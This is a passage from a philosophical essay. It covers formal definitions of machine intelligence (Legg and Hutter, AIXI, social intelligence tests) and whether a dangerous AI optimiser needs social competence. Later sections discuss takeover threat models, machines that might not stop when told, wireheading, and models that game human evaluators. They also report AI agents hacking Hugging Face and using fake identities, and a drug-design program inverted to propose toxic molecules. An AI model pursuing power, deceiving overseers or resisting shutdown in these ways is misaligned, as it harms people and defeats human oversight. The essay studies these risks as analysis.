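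Deep Blue has a very low score. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that just records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The theorem-prover that cannot chat would also score low if it could only prove theorems, because it would be narrow. A chatbot that could only chat would score low for the same reason.

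Legg and Hutter consider only what an agent achieves, not how it does so. They would therefore call Block's enormous table of stored replies intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI begins by treating each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment. After every observation, it raises the probabilities of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent could do so.

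Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. To find the shortest program that prints a given string, we would have to know what every shorter program prints, which the halting problem makes impossible in general. Like Edmonds and Gershenson's never-ending learner, we could keep running all the programs and note the shortest one that has printed the string so far, but we would never know when we had the right answer.

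AIXI is even further from being computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that it is not even "limit computable", which means that no trial-and-error process of this kind is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices. The score is easier to approximate. Legg and Veness (2011) did so in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by testing agents in a sample of environments generated by short programs.

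### A maze and a bargaining game

The equation has no term for other agents. Some environments contain them, since a program can describe an opponent or a trading partner, but the equation treats them like any other part of the environment.

Suppose the only two environments are a maze with a complexity of 10 and a bargaining game with a complexity of 17. The game is more complex because its program also has to describe the other bargainer. (Real programs would be much longer.) The game's program is seven digits longer, so the game has 1/128 of the maze's weight. Agent A solves the maze perfectly but gets nothing in the game, while Agent B does slightly worse in the maze and bargains perfectly.

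| | Maze | Bargaining | Legg and Hutter's weights (maze = 1) | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.908 | 0.95 |

Agent A has no social competence but is more intelligent according to the equation. Perfect bargaining earns B less than one hundredth of what A gets for the maze. With equal weights, B is far ahead. The agents' abilities are the same in both calculations, so whether social skill matters depends only on the choice of weights.

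The weights also depend on the programming language. If a language had a built-in instruction for simulating a bargainer, the program for the game might shrink from 17 digits to 13 while the maze's stayed the same length. The game would then have an eighth of the maze's weight, and B would win by 1.025 to 1. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can affect which agent scores higher. They suggest using only very simple languages and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

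No agent can earn more than 1 in any environment, so an agent with no social competence, which earns nothing whenever other agents are present, loses at most the combined weight of those environments. If that weight is tiny, such an agent could still have nearly the highest possible score.

### No free lunch

The environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would have to be zero. Even with a finite number of environments, equal weights can make a measure of intelligence useless.

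Suppose an agent sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible strings of three digits. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one string and 1 in another, so any method of prediction is right for exactly four of the eight. Repeating the last digit works as well as always choosing the opposite. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, generalise this point. All search methods that meet certain conditions perform equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally.

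Edmonds argued that the no free lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that their equation gives environments unequal weights, so the theorems don't apply. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) supports this reply. It explains that the theorems require very strong assumptions that problems lack structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple.

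Some no-free-lunch results don't depend on weights. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) discusses one such result, that every learner fails in some situation. This rules out an agent that succeeds everywhere, but Legg and Hutter need only agents that do better than others overall. They concede that a stronger theorem might one day limit how well computable agents can do.

So the reply succeeds, but it doesn't justify these particular weights. Many other unequal weightings would also escape the original theorems, including one that gives most of the weight to bargaining. Legg and Hutter chose theirs because of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that reason but welcomes their emphasis on performance in many environments. Occam's razor is also a better guide to what an agent should expect before it has any evidence than to which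 abilities we should count as intelligence, and we already know that the world contains other people.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents by votes instead of numerical weights. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, and the agent that wins the election is the more intelligent one. But the maze would count as a vote for A and the bargaining game as a vote for B. With infinitely many environments, someone also has to decide which groups of them count as a majority, and this decision replaces the choice of weights.

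### Environments with company

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, argue that Legg and Hutter's weights leave out most of what intelligence is for. Some of the environments contain life, and a few contain intelligent life, but for most programming languages the combined weight of these environments is almost zero. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare using these weights to designing an intelligence test for agents on Mars.

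They also object that very simple tasks count for too much, since a tiny program can often outperform the cleverest human at them. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) points out that an environment with a complexity of 1 would come up in half of all random draws. Legg and Hutter had themselves wondered whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because human brains are so specialised for processing sensory information.

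A prototype test along these lines gave humans about the same scores as fairly simple programs. The test-taker moved around a small network of cells, collecting rewards left by an agent called Good and avoiding penalties left by another called Evil. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, suggest that one reason for the similar scores is that the test hardly measured social intelligence. Good and Evil just repeated a fixed sequence of moves, so there was nobody to outwit or cooperate with. Another possible explanation is that the test gave people little chance to build on what they had learned, which they do very well elsewhere.

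Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose new weights, which they call the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It comes from an imaginary process that starts with a random environment and several random agents, with simple ones the most likely. The agents act and receive rewards. At each step, every agent has some probability of dying, which is lower if its average reward has been higher:

probability of dying = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

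R is the agent's average reward, which here runs from −1 to 1, and δ and ε are small positive numbers. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the worst possible average has an 11% chance of dying at each step, and one with the best has a 1% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. From time to time a new environment also replaces the old one while the agents stay, so adapting to just one gives an agent no lasting advantage. Over time, the survivors' success depends more and more on their ability to deal with one another. Environments full of such agents therefore get much more weight than they do in Legg and Hutter's equation.

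This would probably make agent B the winner, but the argument for it is weak. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that intelligence is the result of millions of generations of interaction with other living things, and "thus" define it in that context. Their premise is a version of the evolutionary claim, but their definition comes close to the constitutive claim, which doesn't follow from the evolutionary one. Their better argument is that the weights should resemble the conditions in which we expect intelligent agents to act, which for people and most useful machines include other agents.

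The proposal also gives a different definition of intelligence for every number of agents and steps, and no program can compute its distribution exactly. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation in which researchers first test agents alone, then use those that did well as the other agents in a harder test, and so on.

### Measuring social intelligence

A researcher who adds other agents to a test still has to decide which ones. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that if the agents are as responsive as a stone, the test isn't social. If they are very clever, the result depends on how clever they are, and measuring that requires another test.

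Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, make this dependence explicit. They describe an environment as having a number of slots, each of which an agent can fill. Noughts and crosses has two. To measure an agent's social intelligence, they put it in each slot in turn, fill the other slots with every possible line-up of other agents, and repeat this in every environment. The agent's score is its average reward, weighted by environment, slot and line-up:

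social intelligence of π = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i, μ) Σ w(l) × R(π, i, l, μ)

Here μ is the environment, i is the slot that π fills, l is the line-up of agents in the other slots, each w is a weight, and R is the average reward π can expect. For example, suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against beginners and 10% against experts. It scores 0.5 if beginners and experts have equal weight, but 0.82 if beginners have nine tenths of the weight. So the agent's social intelligence has no single value until someone specifies the other agents and their weights.

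The definition measures social intelligence by success rather than friendliness. A cold but effective negotiator has a lot of it, while a generous, outgoing agent that always does badly in company has little. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo distinguish competition, in which agents pursue the same rewards, from cooperation, in which they share them. They also require that an agent's actions and rewards depend on who the others are, so the mere presence of others isn't enough.

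This definition meets Thorndike's demand that a test of social intelligence include someone to respond to, though it allows any kind of agent in place of people. It leaves open how social and general intelligence are related. If every environment has only one slot, there is no other agent, and the formula has essentially the same form as Legg and Hutter's. We could therefore treat general intelligence as the special case with no other agents, or social intelligence as the part of general intelligence that concerns environments with other agents. The mathematics is consistent with both views, so we can't use it to decide whether an agent that does well only in one-slot environments is intelligent.

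### AIXI and its equals

AIXI could not learn that it had met a second AIXI. It considers only environments that a program can describe, and no program can describe AIXI. It would therefore give an environment containing a second AIXI a probability of zero from the start, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. When two players try to predict each other, each has to predict a player who is predicting them, and so on without end. The problem is to find beliefs for both players that give some probability to what the other will actually do.

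*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves it with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs can consult the same device. A program could query the oracle about whether it is about to print 1 and then do the opposite, so the oracle avoids contradiction by answering such questions at random. The paper proves that the best agent for environments of this kind itself belongs in them, so several equally powerful agents can all take each other into account.

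*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own behaviour. Such agents are still far from practical, but some reflective oracles are limit computable, unlike AIXI.

AIXI also stands outside its environment and only exchanges signals with it, whereas a real agent is part of the world it has to understand. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes how hard it is to reason about a universe that contains the agent and is larger than it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that even Self-AIXI, a variant that models itself, doesn't treat itself as part of the environment. This limitation matters for social competence too, because other agents in the same world may be watching the agent, copying it or planning to switch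 it off.

None of this lowers AIXI's score. The set E contains only computable environments, so none of them includes a second AIXI. The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence can therefore fail to recognise an equally intelligent agent. If human behaviour is computable, however, AIXI could learn to predict people very well, and it would have to do so to get the maximum score. A very high score may not require this social competence.

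### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a real program, unlike agents A and B, which are imaginary, and AIXI, which is impossible to build. The researchers gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice on strategy. It began by playing random moves against itself. After each game, it adjusted its neural network to predict the winner better and to give more weight to moves that its own search had found to be good. It played about 44 million games in nine hours. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

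AlphaZero is more general than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help. AlphaZero could retrain itself on the new rules, and the same method also mastered Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). But it trained separately for each game and could do nothing outside them.

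Playing against yourself is formally a game between two agents, but it isn't social interaction in the ordinary sense. The two sides respond to each other's moves and have opposite goals, and the definition of Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo explicitly allows the same agent to fill two slots. But a single network chooses the moves for both sides, much like a woman who plays a board game alone by turning the board around after every move.

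Whether or not self-play counts as social, AlphaZero weakens the developmental claim as a claim about all learners. If self-play isn't social, AlphaZero mastered chess without any social interaction. If it is, a machine can get all the interaction it needs from a copy of itself, and the claim no longer implies that the machine must meet another mind. However, AlphaZero's intelligence is narrow, so its success doesn't show that a machine could acquire general intelligence this way.

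Self-play does reproduce, within a single system, the arms race that rivalry may cause among social animals. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always exactly as good as it was.

But an agent can't learn everything about others from a copy of itself. Nolan Bard and colleagues (2020) studied programs that play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but very badly with unfamiliar partners, because they had developed private conventions that the others didn't share. Chess doesn't reveal this weakness, since a good move is usually good against any opponent.

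### What definitions of AGI count

The problem of weights also affects current definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind 2 points out of 100. They took their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on decades of psychological tests, rather than from looking at machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts this as an advantage, because nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing that a machine does badly in it.

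However, the theory does not determine how much each domain should count, and Hendrycks and colleagues give each 10 points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% for processing speed and zero for storing long-term memories would still collect 9 points from the two domains. He doubts that something that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence is fundamentally social could make the same objection to a machine that scores 98 but has no theory of mind.

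One way to avoid this is to judge a machine by its weakest score instead of adding the scores. Agent A then gets 0 and agent B gets 0.9, however little weight anyone gives to bargaining. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework comes close to this method, and social cognition is one of its ten faculties that a machine must match.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agree with Legg and Hutter that general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but deny that it can be reduced to a single number in any non-arbitrary way. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Neither an excellent result on one kind of task nor an obvious failure would therefore settle whether a machine has general intelligence.

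On this view, neither A nor B is more intelligent overall. A is better in the maze, and B is better at bargaining. This seems right for such a close case, but an agent that does better in every environment scores higher whatever the weights are.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, go further and argue that choosing a definition of AGI is partly a political and ethical decision. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning a concept that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, since calling someone healthy describes her body and implies that it is in good condition. Anyone who defines intelligence must therefore decide which abilities are worth having, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that AI researchers often present such decisions as technical ones.

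Definitions of machine intelligence differ in how they treat social ability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether machines outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so negotiating a contract counts but comforting a friend, which is unpaid, doesn't. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures the fraction of people's jobs a machine could do acceptably. A machine that couldn't deal with people would fail as a nurse but might pass as a proofreader. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. It might do this by persuading customers to buy something or by trading shares without speaking to anyone.

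Legg and Hutter claim that their measure is objective and not anthropocentric. The criticism applies to their measure too, because preferring simple environments is a choice, and in the example it gave bargaining almost no weight. But the criticism applies only to the choice of weights. Once somebody has chosen them, which agent scores higher is a matter of fact, and the agents' results in each environment don't depend on the weights. A mining company that needs a machine to find its way through tunnels should take agent A, and a trade union that needs a negotiator should take agent B, even if they disagree about which is more intelligent.

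## A dangerous optimiser that cannot pass for human

People who worry about dangerous machines have often argued about words when they could, like the mining company, judge a machine by what it can do. In 2013, for example, users of LessWrong, an internet forum where people had been discussing the risks of advanced AI for years, argued about whether a machine that fails the Turing test could be an AGI.

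### Bensinger and Juno_Watt

The argument began in the comments on an essay by Rob Bensinger. He was answering a reassuring view of superintelligent machines (those far more capable than any human). On this view, if such a machine can't understand the instruction "be friendly", it is too stupid to harm us, and if it can, we only have to give it the instruction. Richard Loosemore had similarly argued that a machine would never become powerful if it was so confused that it tried to maximise human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip.

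Bensinger replied that a machine could know exactly what we mean and have no interest in doing it. Programmers have to write the machine's first goals while it is still too simple to understand what "friendly" means. If they make a mistake, the machine may later become clever enough to see what they intended, but it will still pursue the goals they gave it.

He also doubted that programmers could get round this by first teaching the machine what words mean in general, since that might be even harder than teaching it what people value. The commenter Juno_Watt thought this extra difficulty didn't matter, because engineers would have to solve the problem of meaning anyway to build an AGI, and a machine that couldn't pass a Turing test wouldn't be one.

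Bensinger disagreed and wrote that an AGI need not think like a human or know much about humans. He asked Juno_Watt to imagine an alien species about as intelligent as we are. A human probably couldn't pass as one of the aliens any time soon, and an alien might never pass as a human.

This example is better than French's seagulls because it is symmetrical. If the aliens lack general intelligence because they can't pass for us, then we lack it because we can't pass for them. A defender of the Turing test could insist that only the human version counts, but would need a reason other than that a human invented it.

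Juno_Watt replied that this was a matter of definition, not of fact, and that a lot of people consider the test critical to AGI. No experiment could settle the question, but some definitions are more useful than others, and Bensinger compared two. The first defines general intelligence as ability across many domains at about the human level. The second also requires the ability to pass the Turing test. Bensinger thought the second looked ad hoc, because it denies general intelligence to most aliens of human ability just for being bad at imitating one particular species.

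Juno_Watt made a better, practical argument that an AI we can't talk to is not very useful, and not very safe either, because we can't tell it to stop or explain what we dislike about its behaviour. Bensinger answered that a machine can take our instructions without being able to trick us.

He was right, because following instructions, holding a conversation and passing for human are different abilities. Juno_Watt's practical argument is a reason to want a machine that can follow instructions, and perhaps converse. But a machine that understood every order would still fail the Turing test if it truthfully told the judge that it was a machine. The argument also assumes that a machine that understands "stop" will stop, and Bensinger's essay was about why it might not. We can stop a machine that understands nothing, such as a circular saw, by switching it off, and a switch is enough for any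 machine that can't prevent us from using it.

Juno_Watt also pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, expected a dangerous machine to be able to talk its way out of confinement, which would require an excellent command of language. Bensinger replied by distinguishing the "seed" program that people write from the superintelligence it might turn itself into. He accepted that a superintelligence could pass the Turing test if it wanted to, but thought it would work out how to do so by itself. He and Juno_Watt therefore disagreed mainly about earlier and weaker machines, the ones that engineers have to design.

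Neither of them foresaw how soon machines would learn to talk. Another LessWrong commenter thought that passing for human with trained judges was probably harder than developing molecular nanotechnology (building things with atomic precision). The commenter would have been very suspicious of a machine that passed the Turing test before reaching other milestones. Language models have since passed it, at least with untrained judges, and molecular nanotechnology of this kind still doesn't exist. The commenter was wrong about which would come first, but Bensinger's argument depends only on the weaker premise that a machine could have one ability without the other.

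### Any intellectual task

A commenter in another LessWrong discussion argued more directly for including conversation in the definition of AGI. The commenter quoted Wikipedia's definition at the time, the intelligence of a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human can. Chatting is such a task, so an AGI must be able to chat. Other commenters objected that a general intelligence might do its tasks in a recognisably inhuman way and so fail the Turing test. The reply was that they were treating chatting as if it weren't a task. A machine without language also couldn't write books or tell jokes, and if we excuse all these gaps, "general" comes to mean able to do whatever the machine can do.

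That last complaint is fair, because a definition of general intelligence that allowed every gap in ability would include Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* also lists communicating in natural language among the abilities that researchers generally require for intelligence, along with reasoning, planning, learning and representing knowledge.

But the argument shows only that an AGI must be able to chat. Bensinger's alien could learn fluent English and discuss anything we liked, and its tastes and memories could still reveal that it wasn't human. No human being would meet the definition if it required every task that some human can do, such as passing for a native of Helsinki or arguing a case in court. So seeming human to a judge doesn't belong on the list of tasks merely because humans can do it.

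A looser reading is therefore better. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that humans can't learn to play chess as well as the best machines, and that our generality doesn't mean we can do everything. Generality comes in degrees, and we have much more of it than Deep Blue. The philosophers whose article Daily Nous discusses also think we can recognise clear cases without an exact boundary. A human has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it calculates better than any human. A machine that is excellent at science and hopeless with people is somewhere between the two.

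*General intelligence test*, a LessWrong post that followed a dispute about the Turing test, proposes the stricter standard of looking for an agent with "no domains of stupidity". A machine that is hopeless with people seems to have such a domain.

Ignorance is different from stupidity, though. An alien that has never met a human would misjudge us badly out of ignorance, but it could learn. If it lived among us for twenty years and still had no idea that we sometimes lie, it would be stupid about people. By this standard, a machine that has not yet learned to deal with people can be an AGI, but one that could never learn may not qualify, however good it is at physics. Whether such a machine could be dangerous is a separate question.

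### "Optimiser" and "scary AI"

Some people tried to discuss the danger without using the word "intelligence". In a 2012 LessWrong post, *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, Stuart Armstrong asked for evidence for Nick Bostrom's principle that intelligence and motivation are essentially unrelated, so that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. A commenter, cousin_it, described a conversation he had had several times. The other person says that a smart machine would surely be able to tell right from wrong. cousin_it asks them to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that examines every possible action and mechanically chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge, it might turn the whole world into a paperclip factory. The other person objects that this machine would not be truly intelligent, but eventually grants that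 it would be very dangerous.

Two readers then suggested other names for the machine, "outcome pump" and "really powerful optimization process". Yudkowsky (2004) had already remarked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the second name would be more accurate than "Artificial Intelligence" for the benevolent machine he was proposing, although he kept using the usual terms. In 2008 he argued that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is enough for discussing whether a machine could harm humanity on a global scale. If a machine hacks into the internet, builds advanced nanotechnology and kills everyone, it makes no difference that somebody considered it merely mechanical.

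In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) preferred "machine superoptimizer" to "superintelligence", because people associate intelligence with other human qualities. For example, they may expect an intelligent machine to be modest or honest, but hardly anyone expects that of an optimiser. The LessWrong wiki entry *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd, gives a similar reason, which is that a machine could affect the future drastically and in precise ways without being conscious or at all like a human.

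Yudkowsky described intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but he called it stupid because it used millions of species and vast stretches of time. A machine that found its plans by brute force could, like evolution, be a powerful optimiser without being very intelligent.

Dmytry, a LessWrong commenter who often criticised these arguments, objected to the new label too. His example was a program that improves an aeroplane wing design by testing an enormous number of shapes in an airflow simulation. This program optimises a simulated wing. To optimise real wings in the same sense, it would also need a model of the real world, and its symbols would have to refer to real objects. Dmytry thought people switched between the two kinds of program without noticing, because both "optimise". When another commenter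 described a process that modifies its environment to achieve a predetermined result, Dmytry answered that this assumed the conclusion. He suggested calling it "scary AI" and agreeing that scary AI is scary by definition.

He added that this description fits almost nothing we normally call intelligent. Evolution isn't working towards a predetermined result, and a program that designs circuits doesn't act on its environment. A large effect on the world doesn't require much intelligence either, since a simple thermostat with a powerful heater controls a room's temperature very effectively. An intelligent agent might even have very little effect. If two agents have the same goals, including disturbing the world as little as possible, the cleverer one may find a plan that disturbs it less.

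The other commenter still preferred "optimiser", which also covers things that are neither scary nor artificial, and had not meant the description as a definition of intelligence. Someone then replied that it was odd to say "optimiser" assumes the conclusion without saying the same of "artificial intelligence", since people had introduced "optimiser" to avoid the assumptions that come with the older term.

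Dmytry's objection applies to the description but not to the word "optimiser". If an optimiser is any process that searches among possible actions or designs for those that score best on some criterion, the wing program and the paperclip machine are both optimisers. This definition doesn't assume that the criterion concerns the real world rather than a simulation, which is the assumption Dmytry objected to. But the wing program can't hurt anyone unless somebody builds the wing, so we can't tell from the word "optimiser" alone whether something is dangerous.

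Dmytry also doubted that programmers could easily give a machine a goal about real paperclips. The machine might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and count infinitely many, or change the part of its own memory that records success. Researchers call this kind of cheating wireheading. Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that a machine's model of the world can represent paperclips separately from the machine's record of them, so the machine's goal can concern the paperclips themselves. He said only that this was possible in principle, and neither commenter showed how likely programmers were to manage it.

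However, Dmytry granted that a machine can be deadly without any goal about the real world. He described a narrow program that designs a virus, mainly by simulating how molecules interact, and is connected to a laboratory that makes and releases whatever it designs. He thought this program might well kill everyone, but he compared it to terrorists using a scientific tool and said his opponents were worried about something else. The program included rough predictions of how the public and health authorities would react, so it had some model of people. But it did not need to talk to them, and it would do just as badly in a Turing test as the theorem-prover that cannot chat.

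### Does great harm require social competence?

In the same discussion, Armstrong summarised the case that an AGI would be dangerous. He assumed that it could kill us with very little effort or risk to itself. He argued that humans use resources inefficiently, that more resources help with most goals, and that most of the goals an AGI could have are not friendly to humans. He concluded that most AGIs would kill us by default, because controlling our resources would serve their goals better than trading with us.

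This argument does not mention conversation or persuasion, but the machine may need them for the opening assumption to hold. Will_Newsome replied that there were many solid arguments against that assumption. jacob_cannell thought that killing off humanity would become much more difficult as AI advanced, presumably because people would have better machines to defend themselves with. A machine that has to overcome defenders who are watching it and have machines of their own may need to understand what they will do.

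Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that would be strategically important for a machine trying to gain power: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Social manipulation is only one of the six, but some of the others also involve people. A machine that plans against human opponents has to predict them, and most ways of making money require customers. Hackers often get passwords by deceiving employees, though they can also exploit a mistake in a program without contacting anybody. Technological research probably depends least on understanding people.

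AI systems have recently used both technical and social methods. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by attacking its software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has reported that agents used fake identities. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

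The agents that attacked Hugging Face were built on language models, so we can't infer that a machine without any social competence could have done the same. They may have used their knowledge of how people write software and where they make mistakes. But the attack did not depend on winning anyone's trust, so a machine that could find the same weaknesses in the software would not have needed to get along with people.

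Whether a machine needs social competence depends a great deal on how long the harm takes. If a machine tries to take over a country's factories over ten years, people will notice and respond, for example by cutting cables and passing laws, and a machine that can't predict these responses will probably fail. But if a machine controls a dam and opens the gates because this scores best on its criterion, it floods the valley before anyone can react. It doesn't need to know that people live there, and it may open the gates precisely because it doesn't know.

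People can also provide the social competence that a machine lacks. A persuasive criminal could use a weapon designed by a program that can only do chemistry. The owners of a profitable machine may defend it against its critics in court, on television and in parliament, even if the machine has no information about those critics.

A machine could conceivably be brilliant at science and useless with people. One LessWrong commenter argued that humans are extraordinarily specialised for social intelligence, which would be hard for a machine to reproduce. A machine might therefore speed up research in medicine and nanotechnology while failing to understand our social conventions. Language models, by contrast, mastered small talk early, but they learned from human writing. A machine that learned from something else could still be good at science and bad with people.

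A machine can therefore do great harm without social competence, although social competence would let it do more kinds of harm and make it harder to stop. This makes the Turing test a bad way to detect danger, because a machine may be dangerous long before it can pass, and one that could learn to pass may not do so. As another LessWrong commenter observed, an AGI would have no reason to learn to pass for human unless it wanted to trick us, and by then it would probably be too late.

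### AI without models of people

Some safety researchers have proposed building machines that know as little as possible about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into this approach. They use "human model" to mean any part of a system that represents how people think, behave or evaluate things, such as a prediction of which answers people will approve of.

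One of their reasons is about how we check a machine's work. They imagine engineers asking an AGI to design a public transport system for a new city. The engineers first try it on invented cities, and the designs look excellent. If the machine has no model of humans, this is good evidence that the designs are good, because that is probably why they look good to the engineers. If the machine has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found designs that look better than they are. The engineers can't easily detect this, because the machine has learned to satisfy the same judgment they use to check the designs.

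A schoolteacher has a similar problem with a pupil who has learned what she likes to read in an essay. His marks improve, but she can't tell how much more history he knows. A pupil who didn't know her preferences could improve his marks only by writing better essays, or by luck.

Kumar and Garrabrant were also concerned about manipulation. To deceive people deliberately, a machine needs some idea of what they believe. It can still mislead them by accident, as a broken fuel gauge does, but the gauge doesn't adjust its errors to what the driver is likely to check.

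In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger described a version of this idea called "STEM AI". Engineers would train the machine only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also examine its inner workings with transparency tools to make sure its reasoning didn't extend beyond those problems. The resulting machine might be very capable at science but much worse at deceiving people than one that had studied them.

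The most obvious drawback is that a STEM AI would be less useful. It could not negotiate, teach or look after anyone, and Hubinger recognised that it would not compete well at such work. It would be valuable mainly if we most needed AI for science and engineering. Companies that want machines to deal with customers would keep building ones that understand people, so the proposal would protect us only from machines built according to it.

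Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that it is hard to tell a machine what to do if it knows nothing about people. Someone who asks a human architect for a cheap bridge doesn't have to mention that people should be able to cross it safely. A machine without a human model won't fill in such omissions, so the engineers have to think of every requirement themselves. This is the strongest version of Juno_Watt's complaint that an AI we can't talk to isn't safe. Understanding people helps a machine work out what they want, but also helps it deceive them, and which matters more depends on whether it is trying to do what they want. If the engineers aren't sure that it is, they have a good reason to keep it ignorant of people.

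It may also be impossible to keep a powerful machine ignorant of people, because engineering problems contain clues about the people who set them. A machine that designs door handles could infer the approximate size and strength of a human hand, and one that studies computer hardware could learn something about what the hardware's designers wanted computers for. Nobody knows how much a very capable machine could work out from such clues. Engineers could try to remove them, but might also remove much of what makes the problems useful.

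A machine that knew nothing about people could still be dangerous. Hubinger thought the best possible STEM AI would probably still have reasons to come into conflict with us, because resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. He hoped that leaving out human models would make it easier to prevent the machine from developing such goals in practice. Even a machine with no goals in the real world could print a design for something deadly, as Dmytry's program did.

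These proposals would make little sense if an AI needed social competence to count as powerful. They assume that a machine could do advanced science without it and would still need careful supervision. Someone who thinks an AGI must pass the Turing test can accept both assumptions and object only to calling the machine an AGI.

### Refusing to call it AI

If everyone reserved the term "AI" for machines that could pass for human, a powerful optimiser with no social competence would no longer count as AI. It would still run the same program and have the same connections to laboratories, factories or the internet. Its outputs would be just as useful and dangerous, and engineers would need to take the same precautions.

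A warning about "the dangers of AI" would also no longer cover this machine, so listeners might think it was safe or someone else's responsibility. Rules that applied only to AI would not cover it either, unless they had their own definition of AI. Researchers might take less interest in it too. In the 2012 discussion, TheAncientGeek asked why anyone worried about unintelligent but extremely efficient machines should address the AI community, which was generally not trying to build them.

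The danger concerns AI researchers because they are the people who know how to make search and learning more powerful, whatever the resulting machine should be called. Similarly, we would want to talk to a chemist about the explosive risk of ammonium nitrate even if he only wanted to make a better fertiliser.

Refusing to call the paperclip machine intelligent also removes a common reason for thinking it safe. The person in cousin_it's story first said that a smart machine would be able to tell right from wrong, and then had to say that the paperclip machine was not truly intelligent. This may save the claim that all intelligent machines are decent, but the claim no longer covers the paperclip machine, so we can't rely on intelligence to make that machine behave well.

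## A molecule-design system and the legal definition of AI

Dmytry, the LessWrong commenter, imagined a program that could design a deadly virus but could not hold a conversation. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, has since found that it owned something comparable, a program called MegaSyn that proposes new molecules as possible medicines. Machine-learning models predict what each molecule would do in the body, and MegaSyn searches for molecules that score well on these predictions. It normally rewards a predicted effect on a disease and penalises predicted toxicity.

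### Forty thousand molecules

A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery, at a conference on new technologies and the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins admit that the thought "had never previously struck us". To prepare the talk, the company reversed the scoring of toxicity, so that the program looked for harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the chosen threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the models predicted that some of the new molecules would be even more toxic.

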